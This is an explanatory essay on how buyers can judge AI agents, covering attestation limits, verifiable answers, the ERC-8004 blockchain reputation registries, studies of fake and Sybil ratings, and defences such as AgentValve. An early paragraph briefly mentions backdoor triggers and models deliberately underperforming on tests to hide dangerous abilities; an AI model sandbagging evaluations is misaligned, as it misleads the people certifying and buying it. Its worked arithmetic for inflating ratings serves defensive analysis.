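An attestation doesn't show whether the test is any good. A developer can obtain a valid attestation for a perfect score on ten easy questions, or run twenty tests and publish only the best result. In Laminator, Duddu and colleagues rely on an outside organisation to certify that a test set is suitable, because the hardware can't check this. The model may also have seen the questions in training. Keeping the questions secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, makes this less likely.

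**The audited system may differ from the one in use.** The equation doesn't include a system prompt, sampling settings or tools, so a score for a bare model may not apply to an agent built on it. Schnabl and colleagues also let a provider audit a quantized copy and then serve the full model, because they consider the copy a reasonable approximation. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit version 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

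**How often it fails on rare inputs.** Even a perfect score on 500 randomly chosen questions is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%, because a model with that rate still has a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

That would mean about 60 failures in 10,000 jobs. Random questions are even less useful against a backdoor, because they would almost never contain the trigger. Models can also deliberately do badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. The attestation would then certify a misleading score.

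If one model finds 90% of the serious bugs in a test and another finds 60%, the buyer of review 17 has a reason to prefer the first model. But its score can't show whether review 17 missed a bug.

### Answers that anyone can check

For some tasks, the buyer can check the answer directly. If an agent claims that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim. This check works regardless of which model the agent used or whether it guessed.

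Formal proofs work the same way. An agent can write a mathematical proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check line by line. The buyer has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but doesn't have to trust the agent. An attestation of the model would add no evidence that the theorem is true.

Code can also be checked if it comes with a complete specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Suppose a buyer orders a program that sorts lists and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the buyer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. An agent can then supply a formal proof that its program meets both conditions for every possible list, but the proof can't show that the conditions describe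 what the buyer needs.

If Review 17 had reported a bug, the agent could have included a test that makes the program fail, and the buyer could have run it. "No serious bugs found" is much harder to confirm, because no single test can show that there are none. If the code had a complete specification, the buyer could ask for a proof that the change meets it, and would no longer need to know whether Opus 4.7 wrote the review. But most software has no such specification, and neither does financial advice. Someone choosing an agent for this kind of work will also want to know how its earlier jobs turned out.

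## The ERC-8004 registries for agent identity and reputation

A buyer who can't check a code review can still ask how the agent's earlier clients fared. On an ordinary marketplace, the site's operator collects the ratings and decides which ones to show. ERC-8004 is a proposal to keep them on a blockchain instead. It is one of the Ethereum Requests for Comments (ERCs), a series of proposed standards for software on the Ethereum blockchain. Contributors from the software company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google published the first draft in August 2025, and a co-author from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase joined later. The contracts have run on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026, but *AgentValve* (2026), an October paper on payments between agents, still calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard.

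### Why record ratings on a blockchain?

An agent with 500 good ratings on one marketplace normally starts from zero on the next, because the first marketplace controls the ratings. A public registry lets every marketplace read the same ratings. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account promised that ERC-8004 would bring "portable reputation" and AI services that could "interoperate without gatekeepers".

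Complaints are also harder to hide in a public record than on a marketplace, which can quietly delete them. Under ERC-8004, only the client who wrote a rating can withdraw it, and the contract then marks it as revoked but leaves it readable by anyone. Smart contracts can look up ratings too, so a contract that places orders could skip every agent with an average below 90.

In practice, an agent's reputation is less portable than advertised, because each blockchain has its own registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first study of the registries on several blockchains. It found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. An agent's average rating on one barely predicted its average on the other (the correlation was 0.05).

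A registry on a blockchain can still have an operator. The registries in Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, a version for the Filecoin blockchain, are upgradeable and have an owner. Whoever controls an upgradeable contract can usually replace its rules. Old entries would stay in the blockchain's history after an upgrade, but the new contract could count them differently. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected to having a single registry per blockchain, asking who would decide on upgrades and set the price of registration.

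### From registration to a first rating

If the agent that sold review 17 wanted to build a record on Base, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent's owner calls the Identity Registry, which creates a token with the next free number. The token is an NFT, a unique item that the owner can keep in a digital wallet or sell.
2. The owner gives the token a link to a registration file. This file contains the agent's name, a description, the addresses where clients can reach it and the kinds of evidence it supports, such as client ratings or TEE attestations.
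3. A buyer finds the agent, sends it the code, pays and receives the review. The registries play no part in this step.
4. The buyer rates the agent through the Reputation Registry. A rating is a whole number with a stated number of decimal places, plus up to two tags for what it measures. The buyer might send 85 with no decimals and the tag "quality", while a monitoring service might report 99.77% uptime as 9977 with two decimals.
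5. The buyer can add a link to a feedback file with a comment, the task and a reference to the payment, along with a hash of the file.
6. The contract checks that the rating doesn't come from the agent's owner or an account authorised to operate the agent, and then stores it.

| Stage | On the blockchain | Only in a linked file, or nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The agent's number, its owner, its payment wallet and the link | Name, description, service addresses |
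| Job | Nothing | The code, the prompt, the model and the review |
| Payment, if the buyer pays on the blockchain | Payer, recipient, amount and time | What the payment was for |
| Rating | The reviewer's account, the number, the tags, and the link and hash of any file | Comment, task, payment reference |

The reputation registry writes the link to a feedback file and the file's hash only to the blockchain's event log, which people and ordinary programs can search but smart contracts can't read. A contract that sends work to well-rated agents can therefore read a score of 85 but can't check whether the reviewer attached any evidence.

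A file on an ordinary website can also change or disappear without a trace on the blockchain. Readers can detect a change to a feedback file by checking its hash. *ERC-8004* suggests storing files on IPFS, a file-sharing network where a file's address contains a hash of its content. Some owners avoid the problem by putting the whole registration file in the link, including the owners of 81% of the agents on BSC.

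Real ratings can be hard to interpret even when they come with a feedback file. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 that an agent on Ethereum received the day after the launch. The comment reads "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." It mentions no task or payment, and seems to praise the standard more than the agent's work. In June, another reviewer gave agent 54,677 on Base a rating of 82 for "accuracy" (Quicknode, 2026). That agent decompiles smart contracts, turning their compiled code back into something readable. But the feedback file describes a check of the agent's registration, metadata and responsiveness, and doesn't mention any contract the agent had decompiled.

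The ratings belong to the token, not to a model or a prompt. An owner could earn fifty good ratings with Opus 4.7, switch to a cheap model and keep them all. If the owner sold the token, the Identity Registry would clear the payment wallet and the new owner would have to prove control of another one, but the ratings would remain. *ERC-8004* acknowledges a similar limit, that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

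One developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* doubted that ratings would help even if an agent never changed, because the same agent rarely does a task the same way twice. The developer gave the example of a trading agent that makes a 200% profit in one market and loses money in the next. This objection seems too strong, because a long record can show how often an agent succeeds without predicting the next result. But the record would need many independent ratings of similar work by the same system to be useful.

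The client also has to know how the job turned out. The buyer of review 17 may be satisfied with "no serious bugs found" and rate the review 85, then discover a serious bug three months later. The buyer can revoke the rating and submit a lower one, but has little reason to do so.

### Who calculates the score?

ERC-8004 has no official score, which the software company Ethernal considers its most consequential design choice. Its getSummary function returns a plain average, but the caller has to list the reviewers to include and can limit the average to one tag.

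*ERC-8004* leaves the harder work of assessing agents to outside services. It acknowledges that one party can open many accounts to inflate the reputation of fake agents, and it describes its contribution as making signals public in a common format. Competing services could then use the same data to rate reviewers, filter out spam or sell insurance. There is a good case for this division of labour, because a scoring formula written into the contract would give cheats a fixed target, and a formula that works for uptime may work badly for code reviews.

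Earlier drafts included one defence, requiring an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a reply from the proposers' side explained that an agent should not be able to withdraw this permission because it would have a reason to do so after every bad rating. But a dishonest owner could authorise its own fake clients, and critics argued that the requirement discouraged feedback without improving it. The deployed contracts no longer include this requirement, so anyone except an agent's owner and the owner's authorised operators can rate the agent. This makes it harder for an agent to block critical ratings and easier for a competitor to submit fake ones.

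The outside services have been slow to appear. Helixa calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for judging reviewers did not yet exist. Without one, a caller has no obvious way to choose which reviewers to list. The easiest option is to get all of an agent's reviewers from the contract and pass the whole list to getSummary, which returns an unfiltered average.

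### 173,473 registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BSC and Base from the launch to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
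| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that declared a service. Some of those services may not work, since an owner can list any address. Agents rarely became active later. On Ethereum and BSC, more than 90% of the owners who registered without a link and then added one did so within a day.

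A few owners account for many of the registrations. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total, and 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of all agents. On BSC, most agents have the same description. The phrase "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appears in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC.

Bulk registration can be legitimate. An account linked to the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so it was probably giving identities to users. It is also reasonable to reserve an identity before building the agent. But using the number of registrations as a count of working agents overstates that count by a factor of about 14.

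The ratings don't concentrate on the working agents either. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file at the end of the study. Their reviewers may have known them from another platform, but a new client couldn't use the registry to find out what those agents do or how to reach them.

### How many ratings it takes to change a score

A plain average of ratings makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Ratings with the same tag can still use different scales. Half of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, which suggests a five-star scale, while others went as high as 100. If one client gives an agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the average is 45, even though both clients were fairly happy.

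The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating x that would bring its average to a target t is:

x = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has ten ratings that average 60, its owner can raise the average to 90 with one more rating of (11 × 90) − (10 × 60) = 390.

A careful service would discard a rating of 390 or count it as 100. With a cap of 100, the owner needs k perfect ratings:

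k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

In this case, k = 10 × 30 / 10 = 30. The agent then has 40 ratings that add up to 3,600, for an average of 90. The owner can't send the 30 extra ratings from its own account, but it can open another account for free and send them all from there. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

The only cost of submitting a rating is the transaction fee, which had a median of $0.0027 on Base. Thirty ratings would cost about $0.08 on Base, $0.13 on BSC and $1.65 on Ethereum.

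The cost of inflating an agent's average rating grows only in proportion to the number of honest ratings it has. To raise an agent with 1,000 ratings from 60 to 90, the owner would need 3,000 perfect ratings, which would cost about $8 on Base. Most agents need far fewer. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the typical one needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88%, depending on the blockchain, needed no more than five.

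Damaging a competitor's reputation is even cheaper. If an agent has ten ratings that average 90, five ratings of zero lower the average to 60 and cost just over a cent on Base. Without limits on rating values, even a long record offers no protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the money at stake. Among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. The comparison is rough, because an agent's past income doesn't measure what a cheat would gain from a better score. The $0.70 also suggests that there was little trade for a cheat to exploit. It is still unknown whether manipulated scores have cost any buyer money.

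### Payments as evidence of a job

An obvious check on a rating is whether the reviewer hired the agent, and a payment record is some evidence of that. The standard's examples use x402, a payment system named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A client asks a server for a service, and the server replies with the code and its price. The client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and carries out the transfer, usually in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The transfer leaves a public record of the payer, the recipient, the amount and a nonce that identifies the payment.

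A reviewer can include a reference to such a payment in the feedback file, but the contract doesn't require or check one. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BSC had neither a payment reference nor a link to a task.

Some reviewers may have paid without mentioning it, so the team checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. The transfers could have gone to anyone, so even these reviewers may not have paid the agents they rated. Payment records can't confirm the other ratings, but those ratings aren't necessarily false, because a client might have tried the agent for free, used another currency or paid from a different account.

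Even when a rating cites a payment, it can be hard to match the payment to the right agent. Of the 669 Base ratings that cited an x402 payment by its nonce, 668 pointed to transfers into the same escrow contract. This contract holds clients' money for many agents and, when a job is done, pays it to addresses that don't match the wallets in the Identity Registry. Agents that receive money directly sometimes share a wallet, so the transfer doesn't show which of them the client was paying.

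A correctly matched payment still wouldn't show what the client bought or whether the work was any good. An owner can also hire its own agent from a second account, which produces a genuine payment reference and returns the money to the owner, minus any fees.

Honest companies can have trouble proving their history too. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8004* works with agents that keep their money with a custodian, a regulated firm that holds cryptocurrency for others. The custodian's key signs the payments, and if it also signs the feedback, the agent's financial history builds up under that key. If the company later switches custodians, the history stays under the old custodian's key.

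### Reviewers funded by the same account

Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil identities, meaning accounts that one party controls but presents as independent. A new account needs cryptocurrency to pay its first transaction fee, so someone has to send it some. For each reviewer, the team found the first account that funded it, then that account's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers led back to the same source, the team flagged all of them. It also linked reviewers on different blockchains if they had the same first funder.

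| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers, as a share of all reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents, but 81% of those with a valid file and a service, which are the agents a buyer might hire.

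A shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and two strangers whose withdrawals come from the same exchange-owned account would have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as first funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges. A platform that covers its users' first fees from an ordinary account would also give those users the same first funder.

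On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the ratings with a payment reference and the same share of those with no evidence at all. The paper concludes that a payment reference is no sign of a genuine rating. But the method would also produce these figures if it flagged most accounts on Base regardless of who controlled them.

The method can also miss cheats, for example if they fund each account from a different exchange. Its percentages could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of fake reviewers.

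The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They rated only 312 agents and gave the same score, 70, in 73% of their ratings. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. An honest automated testing service might produce a pattern like the one on BSC, but a buyer should still count those 20 accounts as one opinion.

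### A second study and later registrations

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study of Ethereum alone, OB-David counted 34,338 agents by June 9, 2026, about 2,000 more than Xiong and colleagues had found four weeks earlier. (Another of the study's tables adds up to 34,019.) Only 1,652 agents (4.8%) had any reviewer, the same share as in the earlier data, and 1,473 of those had a reputation based on just one reviewer.

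OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rated each other and that most ratings came from ordinary accounts. Programs may have written some of these ratings, since they can also control ordinary accounts, and an agent can rate others without registering. When a reader asked below the study whether the data might miss evaluations made outside the blockchain, OB-David replied that such gaps were probably significant on Ethereum, largely because of its high fees. The registry could therefore miss much of the real trade, and a buyer could use only the ratings that were recorded.

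The registry on Base also kept growing. It assigns agent IDs in order, and agent 54,677 was rated on June 6, which implies about 3,700 new registrations since May 13.

### The unfinished Validation Registry

A third registry records checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a hash and a link to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator might rerun the job with money at stake, check a zero-knowledge proof or verify a TEE's quote. It then records a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean "failed" and 100 "passed", and can add a link to its evidence. It can update the result later, for example from provisional to final.

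For the code-review agent, a recorded result of 100 could show that Opus 4.7 wrote review 17, but the record would be only as reliable as the validator. The agent's owner chooses the validator and decides which jobs to submit, so it could pick an accomplice or leave out jobs that would fail. A careful buyer would ignore results from unknown validators and ask how many jobs had no result.

So far there are few validation records to look up. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on any of the three main networks by May 13. According to 0G Labs (2026), the official repository added addresses for 0G's network on June 11, but only for the Identity and Reputation Registries. Quicknode's *Indexer status* lists the Validation Registry as not deployed on another network, Abstract. Chain.Love warns developers that this part of the standard is "still under active update and discussion with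 the TEE community".

Some validators have started building for the registry anyway. AgentChain, the service that settles disputes by narrowing them to one step, has written an adapter that records 100 if a provider wins a dispute and 0 if it loses. The adapter also posts the result as a rating in the Reputation Registry, which would give buyers a few ratings based on a check instead of an opinion. When its developer described it in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, the adapter was running only on a test network, where the money has no value.

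### Draft standards for group decisions, discovery and escrow

In October 2026, Ethereum's standards repository accepted two more drafts for AI agents (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, 2026). Acceptance means only that a draft is open for discussion, and neither is an adopted standard.

ERC-8436 sets out how a group of agents, people or contracts can make a decision together. Two registries would record the group's policies, issues, ballots and results, and members could appeal. For example, a panel could use it to decide whether review 17 was good enough to deserve payment. The registries wouldn't move money, so a separate contract would have to act on the result. Later readers could check how the panel reached its decision.

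ERC-8444 is about finding agents and work. It would let a directory entry point to one of four things on a blockchain: a skill that an agent can run, a task that someone wants done, an agent's identity or another directory. This could help a buyer find more code-review agents, but it provides no evidence of which ones are good.

*ERC-8183*, a February draft by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), has more to do with the quality of ratings. Crapis also co-wrote ERC-8004. The draft proposes a standard contract for paid jobs, in which the client locks up the fee, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator accepts or rejects it. If time runs out, the client gets the money back. The evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons, and other systems, including ERC-8004, could use the outcome as part of the agent's reputation.

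A rating tied to such a job would at least show that someone had put up money and that an evaluator had accepted the work. Its value as evidence would depend on who the evaluator was, since only the evaluator can mark a job as complete. An owner who controlled the client, the agent and the evaluator could still produce any number of successful jobs, paying only the fees.

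## Ways to make agent reputation harder to fake

Most of the fake ratings described so far are possible because an owner can open as many accounts as it likes. Identities are also plentiful, and *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026. If a registry could tell which accounts have the same owner, it could count their ratings as one. Research going back to 2002 explains why this is hard and what a registry can do instead.

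### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how participants in a network can tell whether two accounts belong to different parties, if they know each other only through messages and have no central authority to ask. The model is generous to the defenders, since every message arrives and everyone can use encryption. Even so, the only direct way for two accounts to prove that they are separate is to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

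- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass for 1,000 participants. If a phone can solve the puzzle in time, a large server can solve it for many fake accounts.
- If the tests take place at different times, there is no limit at all, because the attacker can use the same computer for one account after another.
- Suppose participants also accept any account that q accepted accounts vouch for. An attacker who gets q accounts accepted can then vouch for as many more as it likes.
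- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can obtain one account for every q honest participants, by showing a different account to each group of q.

Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. An open agent registry is far from meeting those assumptions, because new agents join every day and their owners' computing resources may range from a laptop to a data centre.

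Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

### What free accounts cost newcomers

Free accounts also let a cheat abandon a bad reputation and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models the harm this does to everyone else. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every account, but players can switch to a new account for free. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake.

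With permanent accounts, the threat of one round of punishment is enough to sustain almost complete cooperation. With free accounts, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that newcomers cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them. Starting again then costs as much as cheating gains. The average score per round is about:

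1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of players leave after each round, players lose about 5% of the value of full cooperation when accounts are free. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but keep happening, and α is below 0.3. In a market for code reviews, a newcomer's dues might be charging a low price or waiting for payment until the buyer has checked the work. Honest newcomers have to accept these terms too, because buyers can't distinguish them from returning cheats.

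An entry fee could replace the dues, but a single fee doesn't suit everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average and can each expect about 10 points in total. Money matters 100 times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Cheating gains 1 point, so to deter a wealthy player, the fee must be worth at least 1 point to that player. The same fee is worth 100 points to a poor player, ten times what they can expect from the whole game.

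### Scores that depend on who asks

If a registry can't tell how many people are behind its accounts, it can try to calculate scores in a way that makes extra accounts, known as Sybil identities, useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which formulas could do this in a fixed network of accounts that rate each other. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores which account is which. Examples include an average of all ratings and PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search ranking. Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric formula can resist Sybil identities.

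For example, a cheat could create a fake copy of every account in the network and have the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. The copy of the best agent would then have the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. Lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, state a stronger theorem, that no symmetric formula can protect its ranking even against cheats who add only one account.

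A formula can avoid this problem by starting from an account that the buyer already trusts, usually the buyer's own. A cheat can copy the rest of the network but can't make the buyer trust the copy. One such formula, maximum flow, treats each link of trust as a pipe with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the most that can flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes together. If the only pipe into a cluster of fake accounts has a capacity of 10, no account in the cluster can score more than 10, however large the pipes inside it are.

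Under maximum flow, an agent may still be able to overtake a rival by withdrawing its trust in that rival. Suppose the buyer trusts agent A with 10 and agent B with 5, and A trusts B with 10. Then A scores 10 and B scores 15. If A withdraws its trust in B, B falls to 5 and A moves ahead. This may be why Loiseau describes maximum flow as protecting scores but not rankings, although Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it protects both. According to Loiseau, PathRank, which scores each agent by the shortest path from the buyer, does protect both. An agent can lengthen only the paths that run through it, and the agents at the end of those paths already rank below it.

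*Anduin*, a proposal from November 2026, applies maximum flow to marketplaces. It follows routes from the buyer to a provider the buyer has paid, then to another buyer who paid the same provider, and finally to a new provider. Each link's capacity reflects how much business the pair has done. *Anduin* proves that a buyer who has done $50 of business with known providers can't give any new provider a score above 50. This cap can make scores less useful, because two providers that both reach 50 tie even if one has a much better record.

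Stannat and colleagues point out a larger gap, which is that a cheat with a score of 10 could open 1,000 accounts that each score 10. No single account has gained anything, but the cheat can take $10,000 from a buyer willing to risk $10 on each. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) therefore aims for "Sybil tolerant" reputation, which limits the benefit of fake accounts without trying to prevent them.

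### AgentValve: a shared limit for all the fake accounts

AgentValve, a payment system that researchers at Purdue University and other organisations proposed in October 2026, closes this gap by letting each unit of trust support only one payment at a time. Each trust link from one agent to another has a capacity in dollars or another currency. A buyer can pay an agent only if paths of trust with enough spare capacity lead to that agent. A smart contract makes the payment and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two payments can't use the same capacity at once.

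Suppose the buyer of review 17 trusts a testing agent with $30 and a documentation agent with $20. Both are honest, but each trusts a cheat with $10. The cheat creates 1,000 fake code reviewers and links them to itself with $1,000 each:

1. The buyer wants to pay $15 to the first fake reviewer. The contract finds $10 of capacity through the testing agent and $5 through the documentation agent, so it allows the payment and reserves that capacity.
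2. The buyer then tries to pay $15 to the second fake reviewer. Only $5 of capacity still leads from honest agents to the cheat, so the contract refuses.

The 1,000 fake accounts can therefore put at most $20 at risk between them. In general, let C be the total capacity of all links from honest agents to the cheat's accounts. The amount that honest agents can lose at any moment, F, satisfies:

F ≤ C

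Extra accounts, fake ratings and payments within the cluster don't change C. The buyer's feedback on the first payment does:

| Buyer's feedback | Effect on the reserved $15 | New limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The capacity becomes available again, and the buyer gets a direct $15 link to the fake reviewer | $35 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | The capacity becomes available again | $20 |
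| Negative | The capacity disappears permanently | $5 |

The limit applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If the buyer never notices that the reviews are worthless, the deadline passes and the cheat can take another $20, for a total of $200 after ten rounds. If the buyer mistakenly praises the bad reviews, the limit rises.

### Testing AgentValve

To test the system, the researchers built a network from Ethereum payments made between January 29 and August 2, 2026. They included only payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents, and treated each one as if the payer had been satisfied. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. The researchers then chose parts of it to act as cheats and added up to 10,000 fake accounts to each.

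The test compared AgentValve with two policies that set an agent's spending limit from the number or total value of its positive ratings. Under those two policies, 10,000 fake accounts put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one did, while under AgentValve the amount did not change. This follows from the inequality above, so the test mainly confirms that the design behaves as predicted.

It is less clear how many honest payments would get through. The researchers sampled 100 possible payments of up to about $12 each between owners connected by at least one path of trust. The network didn't have enough capacity for 44 of them. With paths of up to ten links, the system allowed 50. But only 1.8% of all pairs of owners were connected by any path, so without some other source of trust, most pairs could not have paid each other.

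Payments succeeded much more often in a denser network. In a simulation of 8,192 agents with six links each, 99% of payments succeeded when the system could split each one over two paths of up to eight links. The paper predicts that the real market will grow denser, but if honest agents are slow to trust strangers, AgentValve may mostly help clients return to agents they already know. That would still be useful, since 87% of payments in the Ethereum data were between owners who had traded before.

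The sparse network would also make older defences that look for clusters of fake accounts less reliable. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that two of these, SybilGuard and SybilRank, assume that honest accounts are well connected to each other and have few links to fakes. The Ethereum network consists of 137 separate pieces, the largest with only 213 owners, so an honest owner could easily look like part of an isolated cluster.

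A payment over a single direct link would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. At the same prices, the most complicated route tested, with eight paths of eight links each, would cost between $0.67 and $3.36. This might be acceptable for a $500 security audit but not for a $5 code review.

### How attackers could damage the trust network

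A malicious buyer could use negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. It first has to pay honest agents and praise their work, which creates links from its account to theirs. It can then send payments through those links and complain about the results. If a path can have at most H links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between them. In the Ethereum network, the average damage never exceeded $3.60 per dollar. But if an honest agent later refunded the attacker's payment, the trust created by that payment would remain, so the attack could cost less than the formula implies.

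Much of the Ethereum network's connectivity depends on a few links. Removing the most important one disconnected about 12% of the connected pairs, and removing 81, or 5% of the links, disconnected 66%. An attacker can also block capacity, without destroying it, by repeatedly making a payment and withholding feedback until the deadline.

*AgentValve* assumes that the blockchain is secure, that honest buyers give their feedback in time, and that a set of starting accounts, called TrustRoots, is honest. TrustRoots create the first links. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee of, say, $20 to get a $20 link from a TrustRoot that has enough budget left. A cheat who pays the fee and steals $20 once therefore gains nothing. This resembles Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, except that the newcomer can choose the amount. The TrustRoots act as the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary.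 Someone has to choose them, and if one is dishonest, the guarantee no longer holds for the links it creates.

### Better scores, paid ratings and stakes

Changes to the ratings themselves would be simpler. A registry could give each type of score its own scale, so that "quality" runs from 0 to 100 and revenue goes in a separate field. This would prevent a single rating of −155,000 from ruining an agent's average and clients from mixing five-star ratings with percentages.

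A registry could also report the median, the middle rating when all are sorted. One extreme rating hardly changes it, but an owner who submits more than half of the ratings can set it to any value on the scale. Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings of 60. As calculated earlier, its owner needs 30 perfect ratings to raise the average to 90. Raising the median to 100 takes only 11, which would cost about three cents on Base. The median protects well against mistakes and lone vandals, but a capped average works better against an owner with many accounts.

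A registry could also accept ratings only from accounts that have paid the agent. This would have excluded most of the ratings in the ERC-8004 registries, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account. If the owner sends $5, submits a rating of 100, moves the money back and does this 30 times, the blockchain shows 30 paid jobs worth $150, and the owner has lost only the transaction fees. Giving more weight to larger payments doesn't help, because the owner could just as easily circulate $5,000. If a marketplace took a 5% commission, the 30 fake jobs would cost the owner $7.50, but honest clients would pay the commission too.

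Payments are stronger evidence if the score also depends on who made them. In AgentValve and Anduin, sending money between an owner's own accounts does not increase the capacity of the links that lead from the buyer to those accounts.

A registry could instead require every reviewer to lock up a stake. If each stake is $50, an owner with 100 fake reviewers must lock up $5,000. But if nobody catches the fakes, the owner gets the money back and loses only the interest, which at 5% a year is about $21 for a month. The threat of losing the stake works best when someone can show that a party cheated, for example when rerunning a model gives a different output. It is much harder to show that a reviewer who gave a job 100 didn't think it deserved that score. Friedman and Resnick note that such a bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, which many people on the internet would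 distrust.

### Identities that are harder to replace or sell

ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so an owner can sell one together with its ratings. "Soulbound" tokens, which the holder can't transfer, can record an identity's commitments, credentials and affiliations, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Making agent identities soulbound would stop open sales through the registry, but an owner could still sell the private key that controls the account, or the company that owns the account. It would also affect honest owners, because a platform could no longer register agents and then hand them over to its users, and a company that moved to a new wallet after a theft would lose its record. Soulbound tokens also don't limit how many accounts a person can open.

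Proof of personhood tries to set that limit. One version is the "pseudonym party", where people meet in person and each receives one token. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This satisfies Douceur's conditions unusually well, because the tests are simultaneous and everyone has exactly one body. However, attending a party would be a lot of trouble just to rate a code review, and people could sell their tokens afterwards.

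Friedman and Resnick propose a way to give each person one pseudonym without revealing which pseudonym belongs to whom. In their envelope analogy, an applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not applied before, then signs the closed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. She opens the envelope and uses the signed pseudonym. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, do the same electronically.

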